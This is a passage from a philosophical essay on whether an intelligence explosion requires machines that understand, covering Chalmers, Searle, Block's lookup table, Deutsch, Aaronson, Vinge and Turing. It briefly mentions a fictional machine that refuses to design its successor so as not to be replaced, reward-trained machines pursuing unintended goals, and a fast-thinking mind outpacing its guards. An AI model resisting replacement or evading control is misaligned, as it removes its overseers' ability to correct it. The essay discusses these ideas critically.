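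Searle and Block argue that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute by stipulating that intelligence, for this argument, is "measured wholly in terms of behaviour and behavioural dispositions". By behaviour he means a system's physical outputs. If machines produce outputs that seem superintelligent, he says, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious or truly intelligent.

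Chalmers's stipulation can't be false, but it changes the question, so his conclusion doesn't tell us whether machines will have better minds than ours. Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the Singularity, however, is about progress that unenhanced people can't follow. Machines that produce discoveries and designs very quickly would be enough for that, even if they don't understand them.

Chalmers also shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It needs a capacity G, such as programming ability, that machines can pass on in increased form, and a capacity H that people care about and that grows when G grows. Chalmers finds the capacity to do science a more plausible H than, say, the capacity to be happy. Explanatory understanding is another candidate for H, but it is an open question whether machines that get better at programming also come to understand more.

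### The same argument with understanding added

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield was among the critics who thought Chalmers had left out something essential. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on Chalmers's article, reports her view that consciousness is crucial for understanding and "wisdom". Chalmers, in a reply also called *The Singularity*, says that one can equate intelligence with understanding and the argument still holds. On this reading, each step of the argument has to establish more.

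| Step | Intelligence as behaviour | Intelligence as behaviour plus understanding |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | An emulated brain counts if it behaves as a brain does. | The emulated brain must also understand, which Searle doubts. |
| AI leads to AI+ | Engineers extend a method that improves performance. | Extending the method must also increase understanding. |
| AI+ leads to AI++ | Better designers design better designers. | Machines that understand more must be able to make machines that understand more still. |
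| Conclusion | Machines far outperform people. | Machines also understand far more than people. |

Chalmers is right that the second version is valid, as long as "understanding" means the same thing throughout. But its premises are harder to defend than he suggests. Brain emulation has the best claim to produce understanding, because it copies the internal organisation of something that understands. By his own account, though, it isn't clearly extendible. Methods that clearly are extendible, such as machine learning, may produce systems that don't understand anything. Chalmers expects emulated brains to help people find an extendible method. They might, but that method could improve performance without preserving understanding.

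The proportionality thesis has a similar difficulty. Searle's pocket calculator outdoes its designers at arithmetic without understanding it better than they do. Chalmers reports a teacher's parody in which a "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". He doubts this partly because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The same doubt applies to understanding, and removing it would take a separate argument.

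The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes its meaning between steps. For example, someone might predict from a machine's test results that there will be AI in the behavioural sense, then argue that machines with real understanding would create others with more, and conclude that machines will one day understand far more than people. The prediction is only about behaviour, but the later steps start with machines that understand, so the argument needs a further premise that any machine that behaves this way also understands. Kurzweil offered such a premise in 1999 when he said that a good questioner would soon expose a machine without understanding. Chalmers's premise is more cautious, since he requires a machine to duplicate the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs.

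Critics can make the reverse mistake if they show that machines understand nothing and infer that no intelligence explosion is possible. This refutes only the version of the argument that requires understanding, not the one about behaviour.

### Block's lookup table

Chalmers's stipulation counts even Block's lookup machine as intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a huge team of programmers recording every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has "the intelligence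 of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

The table would be enormous. If a language has 20,000 words and a conversation has 500 places for them, the number of possible strings is

20,000⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²¹⁵⁰

Most of these strings are nonsense, but even if only the square root of their number made sense, about 10¹⁰⁷⁵ would remain, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ sensible possibilities each. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that a conversation of fifty exchanges has about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions. His figure of 10³⁶⁷ inputs per exchange gives about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but no universe like ours could hold a table of either size.

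Block replies that this doesn't matter. His target is a view about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He also gives a more familiar case: a man plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until people find out how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

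One of the two main responses to Block comes from McDermott, who imagines that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle convert the program into a table with the same outputs, without anyone having to think of the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should also attribute them to the table. This isn't obvious, because the conversion might remove the processing that made the program intelligent. But the example does weaken Block's claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

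*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a behavioural definition could exclude the table. Block tries to prevent this by letting the programmers decide what the machine should know. They could make it talk like someone who has been on a desert island for twenty-five years, or keep adding recent news.

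For the Singularity argument, where the designs come from matters more than whether the machine understands them. Suppose engineers could ask a lookup table for the plans of a better machine and it printed them. By Chalmers's stipulation, the table might count as AI+. But if people wrote the table, they already knew those plans and everything else it could contribute to an intelligence explosion. If the table came about by accident, which Block thinks is logically possible, its plans would be new and would change the world just as much as a genius's plans. Chalmers's stipulation therefore gives the right answer about consequences even in this bizarre case.

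Block's table would be too large to fit in the universe, so real machines can't work that way. Like Choi's rule book, they need general methods instead of lists, which is the economy Good had in mind. This is a practical reason to expect the machines in an intelligence explosion to have something like Good's representations of meaning, but not to expect them to have whatever Searle thought the man in the room was missing.

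### Searle on superintelligence

In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent machine might pursue some goal at humanity's expense. Searle replied that computers have no intelligence, motivation or agency of their own, because the intelligence we attribute to them exists only relative to observers. He thought a machine without beliefs or desires can't want to harm anyone, so he did not regard computers turning on people as a real danger.

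In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark remarks that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile wouldn't take comfort in the thought that machines can't have goals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the point more carefully in *Human Compatible* (2019). If experts examined a program and found that it would form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, learning that it was also conscious would give them no reason to change their prediction. By the same reasoning, learning that it was not conscious wouldn't either.

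Searle could say that the missile's goal belongs to whoever fired it, which is true when the missile works as intended. But a machine that learns from rewards can end up steering towards something none of its designers wanted, and then it's unclear whose goal it could be except the machine's. Searle may be right that such a machine doesn't want anything in the way a person does, but his conclusion about danger doesn't follow, because the danger depends on what the machine does.

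Motives also matter to the intelligence explosion because Chalmers's defeaters include a lack of motivation. A machine that could design a better one might not be motivated to do it. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that it could gradually improve itself instead. If Searle is right that machines have no desires, this possible obstacle disappears, because a machine wouldn't worry about being replaced and people could program it to keep designing.

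### Design with and without explanations

The physicist David Deutsch gives a better reason to think that the argument needs understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can transform the world because they create explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of what is there and how and why it behaves as it does. Good explanations have "reach", meaning they also apply to problems nobody had in mind when they were found. Newton developed his theory of gravity to explain falling bodies and planetary motion, and engineers later used it to put satellites into orbit. Rules of thumb usually work only in cases like those in which people discovered them.

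If Deutsch is right, a machine without explanations could improve existing designs for a while but would then get stuck. This objection differs from Searle's because it concerns what machines can do. It would mean that even the behavioural version of the argument needs machines with explanatory understanding, since no other machines could produce the behaviour. Deutsch thinks a computer with the right program could create explanations as people do, so he doesn't rule out the explosion in principle, but he wrote in 2012 that nobody knew how to write such a program.

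Dennett's counterexample is evolution. In 1868 Robert Beverley, a critic of Darwin, complained that Darwin's theory implied one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Beverley described the theory correctly and that the theory is true. Natural selection produced eyes, wings and brains just by preserving variations that worked. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. He compares a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família. The two look surprisingly alike, but Gaudí had plans and reasons, while no termite has any idea what the colony is building. Dennett adds that Turing showed a computer can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

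Deutsch accepts that evolution creates knowledge without explanations, but he thinks such knowledge has little reach. Every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, so evolution can't get to a good design through a useless one. Life took over three billion years to get from single cells to people, while people got from the first powered aeroplane to the Moon in 66 years.

Computers can run a blind search much faster than nature can. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell two tones apart. The search succeeded after several thousand generations. Some of the cells the circuit needed had no normal connection to the rest of it, and Thompson couldn't at first explain what they did. This is a small, real example of the unexplained chip. But the circuit relied on physical quirks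 of the part of the chip where it had evolved, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part. The experiment supports both Dennett's claim that a process which understands nothing can design something new and Deutsch's claim that such designs have little reach.

Human inventors, too, often manage with incomplete explanations. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Deutsch could correctly reply that chemists already understood a good deal about the substance they were making. The example suggests that technology needs some explanations, but not necessarily one of why the product works.

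Evolution shows that a process without comprehension can produce beings more intelligent than anything before them, but not that it can do so quickly, as an intelligence explosion requires. Chalmers expects people to create intelligence much faster than evolution did because they can use their own intelligence to do it. If comprehension is a large part of what makes people faster, a machine without it would have to compensate with sheer speed. Whether it could be fast enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields, since a machine can easily test a million circuits in a simulation but can't test a million drugs on patients.

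Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together. On his view, a machine with all the competences of a good research laboratory would already comprehend a great deal.

### What forecasts count as intelligence

Kurzweil often measures intelligence in calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that simulating the functions of a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He rounds the number of people up to 10¹⁰, which gives 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He dates the Singularity to 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing. These figures don't even measure behaviour, since a computer could carry out 10²⁶ calculations per second and do nothing except add random numbers.

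Kurzweil uses the Turing test as his measure of human-level intelligence, and he expects a machine to pass it by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that one would. Under their rules, three judges interview a computer and three people for two hours each. This is a much harder test than a short chat, and the judges can ask for explanations. But the computer passes if it convinces enough of them, however it does so.

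In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for intelligence, which they describe informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent, π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including games, puzzles and artificial worlds. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Environments with shorter programs are simpler and count for more. A 10-bit program gives an environment a weight of 1/1024, and a 20-bit program gives it a weight of about one in a million. An agent is therefore intelligent if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones.

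Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. The formula still shows what a purely behavioural definition implies. Legg and Hutter define π as a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. If a thinking person and one of Block's tables always acted the same way, they would be the same agent π and have the same score.

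Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Despite the word "intellect," he says the definition leaves open whether such a system has conscious experiences. A definition based on performance is enough for his purpose, which is to study what leads to superintelligence and what follows from it.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more explicit. It states that artificial general intelligence (AGI) need not think or understand as people do, and need not be conscious. One of its principles is to look at capabilities, not processes. It ranks systems by how general they are and how well they perform. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

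To count as the first general AI system in a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that can include images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems. All these abilities must belong to one unified system, which could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. This requirement comes closer than the other definitions to requiring explanatory understanding, but Metaculus included it to rule out a collection of separate programs. The system could meet it with a convincing explanation that didn't describe how it had really found the answer.

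*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a good record of prediction, uses a more demanding standard. It requires AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those occupations include teaching, law and scientific research, where people constantly have to explain things and answer unexpected questions. Anyone who thinks understanding is an ability should conclude that such a system would understand a great deal, though a follower of Searle need not.

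None of these definitions requires understanding as a separate condition, so a forecast based on them could come true without settling whether machines understand anything. Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred, and Chalmers replied that it would at least measure something people care about. That is a good reason to use human occupations as a standard in a forecast about the economy or science, but meeting that standard wouldn't show that a machine has a mind.

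### People as software

Kurzweil also expects people to survive as software, which requires more than the right behaviour. Suppose that doctors scan Aunt Bertha's brain, destroying it in the process, and then install one of Block's tables, containing exactly the replies she would have given. Her nephew could talk to her for an hour at a time and notice no difference. But if the table has no thoughts or experiences, Aunt Bertha is dead.

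Kurzweil would say that he means something much closer to a brain than a table. He accepts that nobody can prove a machine is conscious, but according to Chalmers, he holds that machines that appear conscious will almost certainly be conscious. Kurzweil needs a claim like this if people are to survive as software. Good's argument doesn't need it, and Chalmers designed his stipulation to do without it.

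Even a conscious copy might not be enough for a person to survive as software. If the scan leaves Aunt Bertha's brain intact, there will be two of her, and the original would be unlikely to agree to die just because the copy understands everything she does. Awret explains that Chalmers finds an argument for survival from gradual replacement and an argument against it from destructive copying, and they can't both be right. The case for survival as software therefore needs an account of personal identity as well as of understanding and consciousness.

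Kurzweil's claim that future machines "will be human" depends on what he means by "human". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he says we are human because our species seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond its present limits. A machine could meet this condition by its behaviour alone, if "seeks" only describes what it does. But Kurzweil presents the claim as good news for people who fear that machines will replace them, and few of them would be comforted if the machines had no inner life. Bostrom imagines a future full of economic and technological wonders in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Such a future could include an intelligence explosion and everything that Chalmers's behavioural argument predicts.

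## Arguments over the limits of human comprehension

Kurzweil's forecast that unenhanced people will lose track of progress could come true in two ways. New results might arrive before people have understood the earlier ones, even if they could understand each one given enough time. Or some results might be too deep for them ever to understand.

People might fail to understand machines' results because the results come too fast or because some are too deep. A thousand-year pause in the machines' work would separate the two cases, since people would eventually catch up if speed were the only problem but would be no closer to understanding any results that were too deep.

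### An hour of machine research

Most of the reasons Kurzweil gives in *The Six Epochs* concern speed. He says that signals travel at least three million times faster in machines than in brains, and that machines can share knowledge far faster than people can by talking.

Suppose a machine thinks like a human scientist but a million times faster, so that it does about 114 years of thinking in an hour. If it writes one paper for each of those years, a thousand such machines write about 114,000 papers in an hour. A person who spent an hour on each paper and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 57 years to read them, even if they could understand every step.

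A physics student can learn the main results of three centuries in about ten years because teachers leave out the dead ends. At that rate, a person would need nearly four years to learn what one line of machine research had achieved in an hour. Dividing the learning among many people would help less than it seems, because a result from the end of the hour may depend on a long chain of earlier ones, and anyone who wants to understand it has to learn those too.

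A factor of a million may be too high, because Kurzweil compares electronic circuits with neurons, and a circuit may need many steps to do what one neuron does. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that working out whether a neuron fires should not take many more than a thousand transistor operations in a row. If it takes a thousand, a machine with components a million times faster than neurons would think only a thousand times faster than a person. In an hour it would do about six weeks of thinking, which the student would need 33 hours to learn. She would still fall behind, so the argument from speed holds even if Kurzweil's figure is much too high.

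Some people object that progress can't become too fast for humans to follow, because it would then stop. Kurzweil answers that machines will continue it without humans. He also says that a skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, while machines can keep adding capacity. An explanation might therefore be too long for anyone to read, even if each page were easy. A billion pages would take 1,900 years at a page a minute without sleep.

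None of this shows that any result would be too deep for humans to understand. Kurzweil's imagined scientists are also a million times more intelligent, but he doesn't say what quantity is a million times greater.

### Vinge's wall and the fast dog

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, argues that a Singularity requires superhuman intellect as well as speed. Without that intellect, he writes, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he doesn't count as a Singularity. He allows that a Singularity may never happen if Searle is right, because engineers would then be unable to automate the design of better machines. But this doesn't follow from Searle's argument, which puts no limit on what a machine without understanding can do.

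Vinge compares the coming change with the rise of humanity. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects machines to run these simulations much faster still, and concludes that the result will be as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. The comparison suggests that machines will understand things people cannot, just as people understand things other animals cannot, but he bases it here on the machines' greater speed.

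Later in the essay, Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity," a humanlike mind that runs fast, from "strong superhumanity," which requires more than speed. Even the weak kind would be hard to control. If a prisoner thought a million times faster than the guards, the guards would have about 32 seconds to react to each year of the prisoner's planning. To illustrate the strong kind, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubts that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight unless someone also rewired the dog's mind.

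*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Walsh uses a similar dog to argue *against* the inevitability of an intelligence explosion. However fast the dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess, so faster hardware need not produce greater intelligence. Vinge and Walsh are both right that speed isn't everything. But a difference in kind between dogs and people doesn't show that there is another between people and something more intelligent.

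Vinge also writes that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. This wall is a limit on prediction, and it would exist even if people could understand everything behind it. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge in detail, because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it. A novelist in 1850 could not have described a microwave oven, but he could have understood one with some lessons in physics.

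He admits that strong superhumanity is hard to describe. His examples are minds that communicate at much higher bandwidths than speech and that copy and merge parts of themselves. These minds are strange, but a reader can follow the description.

### Quality superintelligence and cognitive closure

Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, compares a baker who bakes faster with one who bakes better cakes.

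Bostrom supports the idea of quality superintelligence by comparing people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Someone with face blindness, for example, may work out from a haircut or a voice that the woman at the door is their sister, but can't see it at a glance as others do. Perhaps there are mental abilities that all humans lack in the same way.

He also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. Machines that were merely fast could spend centuries of their own time designing one that was better in kind. If so, a Singularity that was at first only too fast for people to follow might later become too deep for them to understand. People might also build such a machine themselves, but that would not mean they understood what it understands.

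The best-known argument that human comprehension is limited in kind comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and humans can grasp some things that monkeys can't. McGinn thinks that humans are cognitively closed to whatever in the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and our senses show us the brain but not consciousness. He argues that neither can give us the concept that would connect the two. He says the connection is perfectly natural and that another kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

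Dennett objected that monkeys don't understand the questions they can't answer, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness and argue about it. This weakens the comparison with monkeys, although understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. The larger difficulty is that McGinn's argument depends on something peculiar to consciousness, while engineers can observe both the unexplained chip's circuit and what it does. Even if McGinn is right about the brain, his argument gives little reason to expect that future technology will be beyond human understanding.

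### Aaronson's argument from computation

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discussed Kurzweil's book in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He thought human-level AI was probably centuries away, an estimate that now looks much too long, but his argument about comprehension doesn't depend on the date. He accepted that machines could be far faster than people, but doubted that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs.

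His reason comes from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, because with enough open brackets it loses count. A Turing machine can, because it can write on as much tape as it needs. One might expect to find machines that are as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata. But it seems that there are none. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some do it more slowly. A universal machine U, given a description of another machine M and an input *x*, produces the same output as M:

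U(⟨M⟩, *x*) = M(*x*)

A universal Turing machine simulates another machine, M, by recording M's state, looking up what M would do next, and changing the record. A person can do the same with a pencil and enough paper. Aaronson concludes that history after the Singularity would not transcend us completely, and that we could understand it by playing it in "extreme slow motion". Sullivan (1998) had drawn the same comparison in a mailing list post, *Re: The Singularity*. He thought that saying nothing could top human understanding was no more presumptuous than saying no future programming language will compute more than today's can.

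Slowing down a recording would work well for understanding Vinge's weak superhumanity, a machine that thinks like a person but faster. If the machine ran ten thousand times faster, a recording slowed by the same factor would show ordinary human thinking, but one day of it would take 27 years to watch. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) expects that people outside a fast machine society would study such recordings but fall further and further behind, until they could no longer record what was happening.

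Hutter adds that people could understand the slowed recording only if intelligence in general has an upper limit and they are not too far below it. Noughts and crosses has such a limit. A child can learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could improve only on the child's speed. Hutter thinks people are unlikely to be that close to the limit of intelligence in general. Aaronson's ceiling doesn't settle this, because it limits what machines can compute, not how well they think, and the same universal machine can run both a dull program and a brilliant one.

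### Following the steps

If a machine doesn't think as people do, the slowed recording shows only its steps, and a person could follow very few of them. If the machine ran at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for a brain, a person who worked through one calculation a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would cover a quarter of a microsecond of its computation. A computer could do this faster, but the person would then be reading its report instead of following the steps.

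More time would not solve the problem either. In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed a table of every chess position with up to seven pieces. In some of them, one side can force a win, but only after more than 500 moves. Anyone who knows the rules can check that each move is legal, and the table shows that it keeps the win. Strong players can follow the whole game but can't say what most of the moves are for, so they lack explanatory understanding of it. The table lacks it too, so this seems to be a case in which neither people nor a machine can explain something that works.

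Some processes may be impossible to simulate even in slow motion. In *Re: The Singularity*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) pointed out that different kinds of computer may need very different resources for the same task. An ordinary computer generally has to track 2*ⁿ* numbers to simulate *n* quantum bits in full. For 300 quantum bits this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen called the argument plausible but not watertight. If it is right, there could be thought processes that no brain or ordinary computer could trace.

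Yet people can understand a process without tracing every step. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described how a quantum computer could factor very large numbers. Nobody could write out everything such a computer does with a number of several hundred digits, but a few textbook pages are enough to explain why the method works. In a follow-up message, Nielsen accepted that the processes we can't trace might not be the ones that matter most. Simulating a process is neither enough for understanding it, as the chess endings show, nor necessary, as Shor's method shows, so we can conclude little about comprehension from Aaronson's theorem about simulation.

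### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. The main passages, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, answer the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world is explicable only to superhumans, and he thinks believing this is like believing in the supernatural. He guesses that any true AI would also be a universal explainer, so we could in principle understand any explanation it had.

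Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is unfair to McGinn, who says that a natural explanation exists. Chimpanzees can't grasp quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch needs to show that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not. The success of science is some evidence for this, since humans evolved to find fruit and yet worked out what happens inside stars. But as one participant in the discussion remarks, if some ideas are beyond humans, humans can't think of them. People who believe in a limit have the same problem, because they can't give an example of such an idea.

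Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them. Evolution makes a limit on our understanding unsurprising, but it doesn't show where that limit is, since we can do calculus without having evolved for it. Quantum mechanics is a doubtful example of such a limit. Physicists disagree about what it implies about reality, but they use it to explain why metals conduct and to design lasers, which takes a good deal of explanatory understanding.

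The other half of Deutsch's argument has a different problem, which is that computers can store and check a billion-page explanation, but nobody could take it in. Deutsch could answer that good explanations are short. For example, we understand a steam engine in terms of pressure and temperature, without knowing where each molecule is.

A short explanation may not always exist. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten digits. Most strings are random and have no pattern to explain. The 500-move chess endings suggest that useful designs can also lack a pattern, at least in part, although someone may yet find a principle behind the moves.

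The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues in *Incomprehensible Minds* that humans can understand just about anything important, "given enough of us and enough time". He also finds it implausible that every concept in the present sciences of mind would miss what matters about future minds. If 100,000 people divided up the billion pages, each could read their share in a week. Companies divide up the design of an airliner in roughly the same way. But each person would understand only their own part, and someone would still have to grasp how the parts fit together. If Kurzweil is right, people would also lack the time that Hanson's argument requires.

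### The man with the pencil

A person who simulates a superintelligence by hand is much like the man in Searle's room. Both follow every rule correctly without knowing what the result means. It is therefore difficult to use one argument and dismiss the other.

Aaronson calls Searle's view of machines "a philosophical dead-end". He doesn't say why in the post, but the usual reason for rejecting it is the systems reply. On that reply, if a person simulated a superintelligence with pencil and paper, the person and the paper together might understand what it was thinking even if the person did not. Aaronson's argument requires the person to understand, so someone who accepts the systems reply can't use simulation alone to show that history would remain comprehensible to people.

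Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A participant in the discussion replies that the understanding then belongs to Einstein and the pencil together. The pencil was useful to Einstein himself, the participant adds, because the important points ended up in his brain, where he could reason with them further. This suggests that Aaronson could repair his argument by saying that people would study the slowed recording, find patterns in it and form explanations, as they do with other complicated things. That may be true, but the reason would be that people are good at explaining, which is Deutsch's claim and not a result about computation.

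Defenders of the systems reply agree with Searle that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but hold that the whole system does. These positions are consistent. Someone who doubts that humans could comprehend a superintelligence needs only the claim that following the rules does not teach the man Chinese, and may also think that the machine understands a great deal. Searle's argument does not imply any limit on what people can understand, since the man could leave the room and take Chinese lessons. But it is inconsistent to hold that working through the rules would teach us what a superintelligence means but would not teach the man what the Chinese means.

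### Enhancement

Kurzweil would help people who can't keep up by adding machinery to their brains. He expects billions of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries to extend human intelligence, and the machine part of each mind to at least double in power every year while the biological part stays the same. If the machine part started out 1% as powerful as the biological part, it would overtake it within seven years and be about ten thousand times as powerful after twenty. Hutter thinks the biological brain would eventually become superfluous, so enhancement would be "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world".

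Whether an enhanced person's comprehension would be her own depends on how her brain and the enhancement work together. Suppose an engineer has an implant that deals with the unexplained chip. If it only supplies the right words when someone asks her a question, she resembles Searle's man after he has memorised the rule book. Everything is inside her head, but she still doesn't know why the chip works. If she can connect the explanation with the physics she already knows, find a mistake in it and apply it to another chip, the understanding seems to be hers. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that even a notebook can be part of someone's memory if he relies on it as other people rely on their biological memory. Understanding requires more than storage, but their argument suggests that it doesn't matter what the parts are made of or whether they are inside the skull.

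One participant in the discussion of Deutsch thinks that if hardware joined his brain slowly and seamlessly enough, his future self could come to understand anything. That self still couldn't explain it all to him now, just as he couldn't have explained to his kindergarten self how group theory applies to semiconductors. Most people would say that an adult's knowledge is her own even though she couldn't have followed it at five. Vinge is less comfortable with this kind of growth, and asks what fellow-feeling a mind that had become great enough could have with "the soul that it was originally". An adult keeps some of the child's memories and character. A mind that gets only one ten-thousandth of its power from the original brain might keep these too, or it might have as little in common with Molly from 2004 as she has with an infant. If so, it would be hard to say that Molly was the one who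 comprehended the Singularity.

Kurzweil's case depends on whether machines can understand because it relies on enhancing people with artificial parts. Progress could outrun people even if the machines behind it understood nothing, but enhanced people can comprehend that progress only if their artificial parts contribute to understanding. If Searle is right, parts that merely run programs can't do this. An engineer's answers would keep improving as an implant of this kind took over more of her thinking, while she understood less and less of what she said.

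## Tests of understanding by behaviour

Someone who wanted to know whether an implant understood the chip, or only supplied the right words, would probably start by questioning it. Alan Turing proposed judging machines this way in 1950, and people have argued ever since about how much the answers can show. Researchers now also test machines with definitions, puzzles, games and number sequences.

### The imitation game

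Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He replaces the question "Can machines think?" with this one because he considers the original too meaningless to discuss.

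In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but it suits the game. He points out elsewhere that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, so a machine pretending to be a man has to hide its speed and accuracy. Turing therefore accepts the objection that a machine might think in its own way and still lose, and claims only that nobody needs to worry about it if a machine can play the game well.

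Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often treat this forecast as the pass mark, although he didn't present it as one.

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He said the same would be true of other people, but instead of arguing about it we follow the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought his own question could be answered without solving the mystery.

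Turing also imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) notes that Turing likened this to an oral examination, which shows whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This is a better answer to Jefferson than the polite convention, because it explains what an examiner could look for. But it concerns explanatory understanding of the poem, and Jefferson could still say that the machine felt nothing when it wrote it.

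### The bet with Kapor

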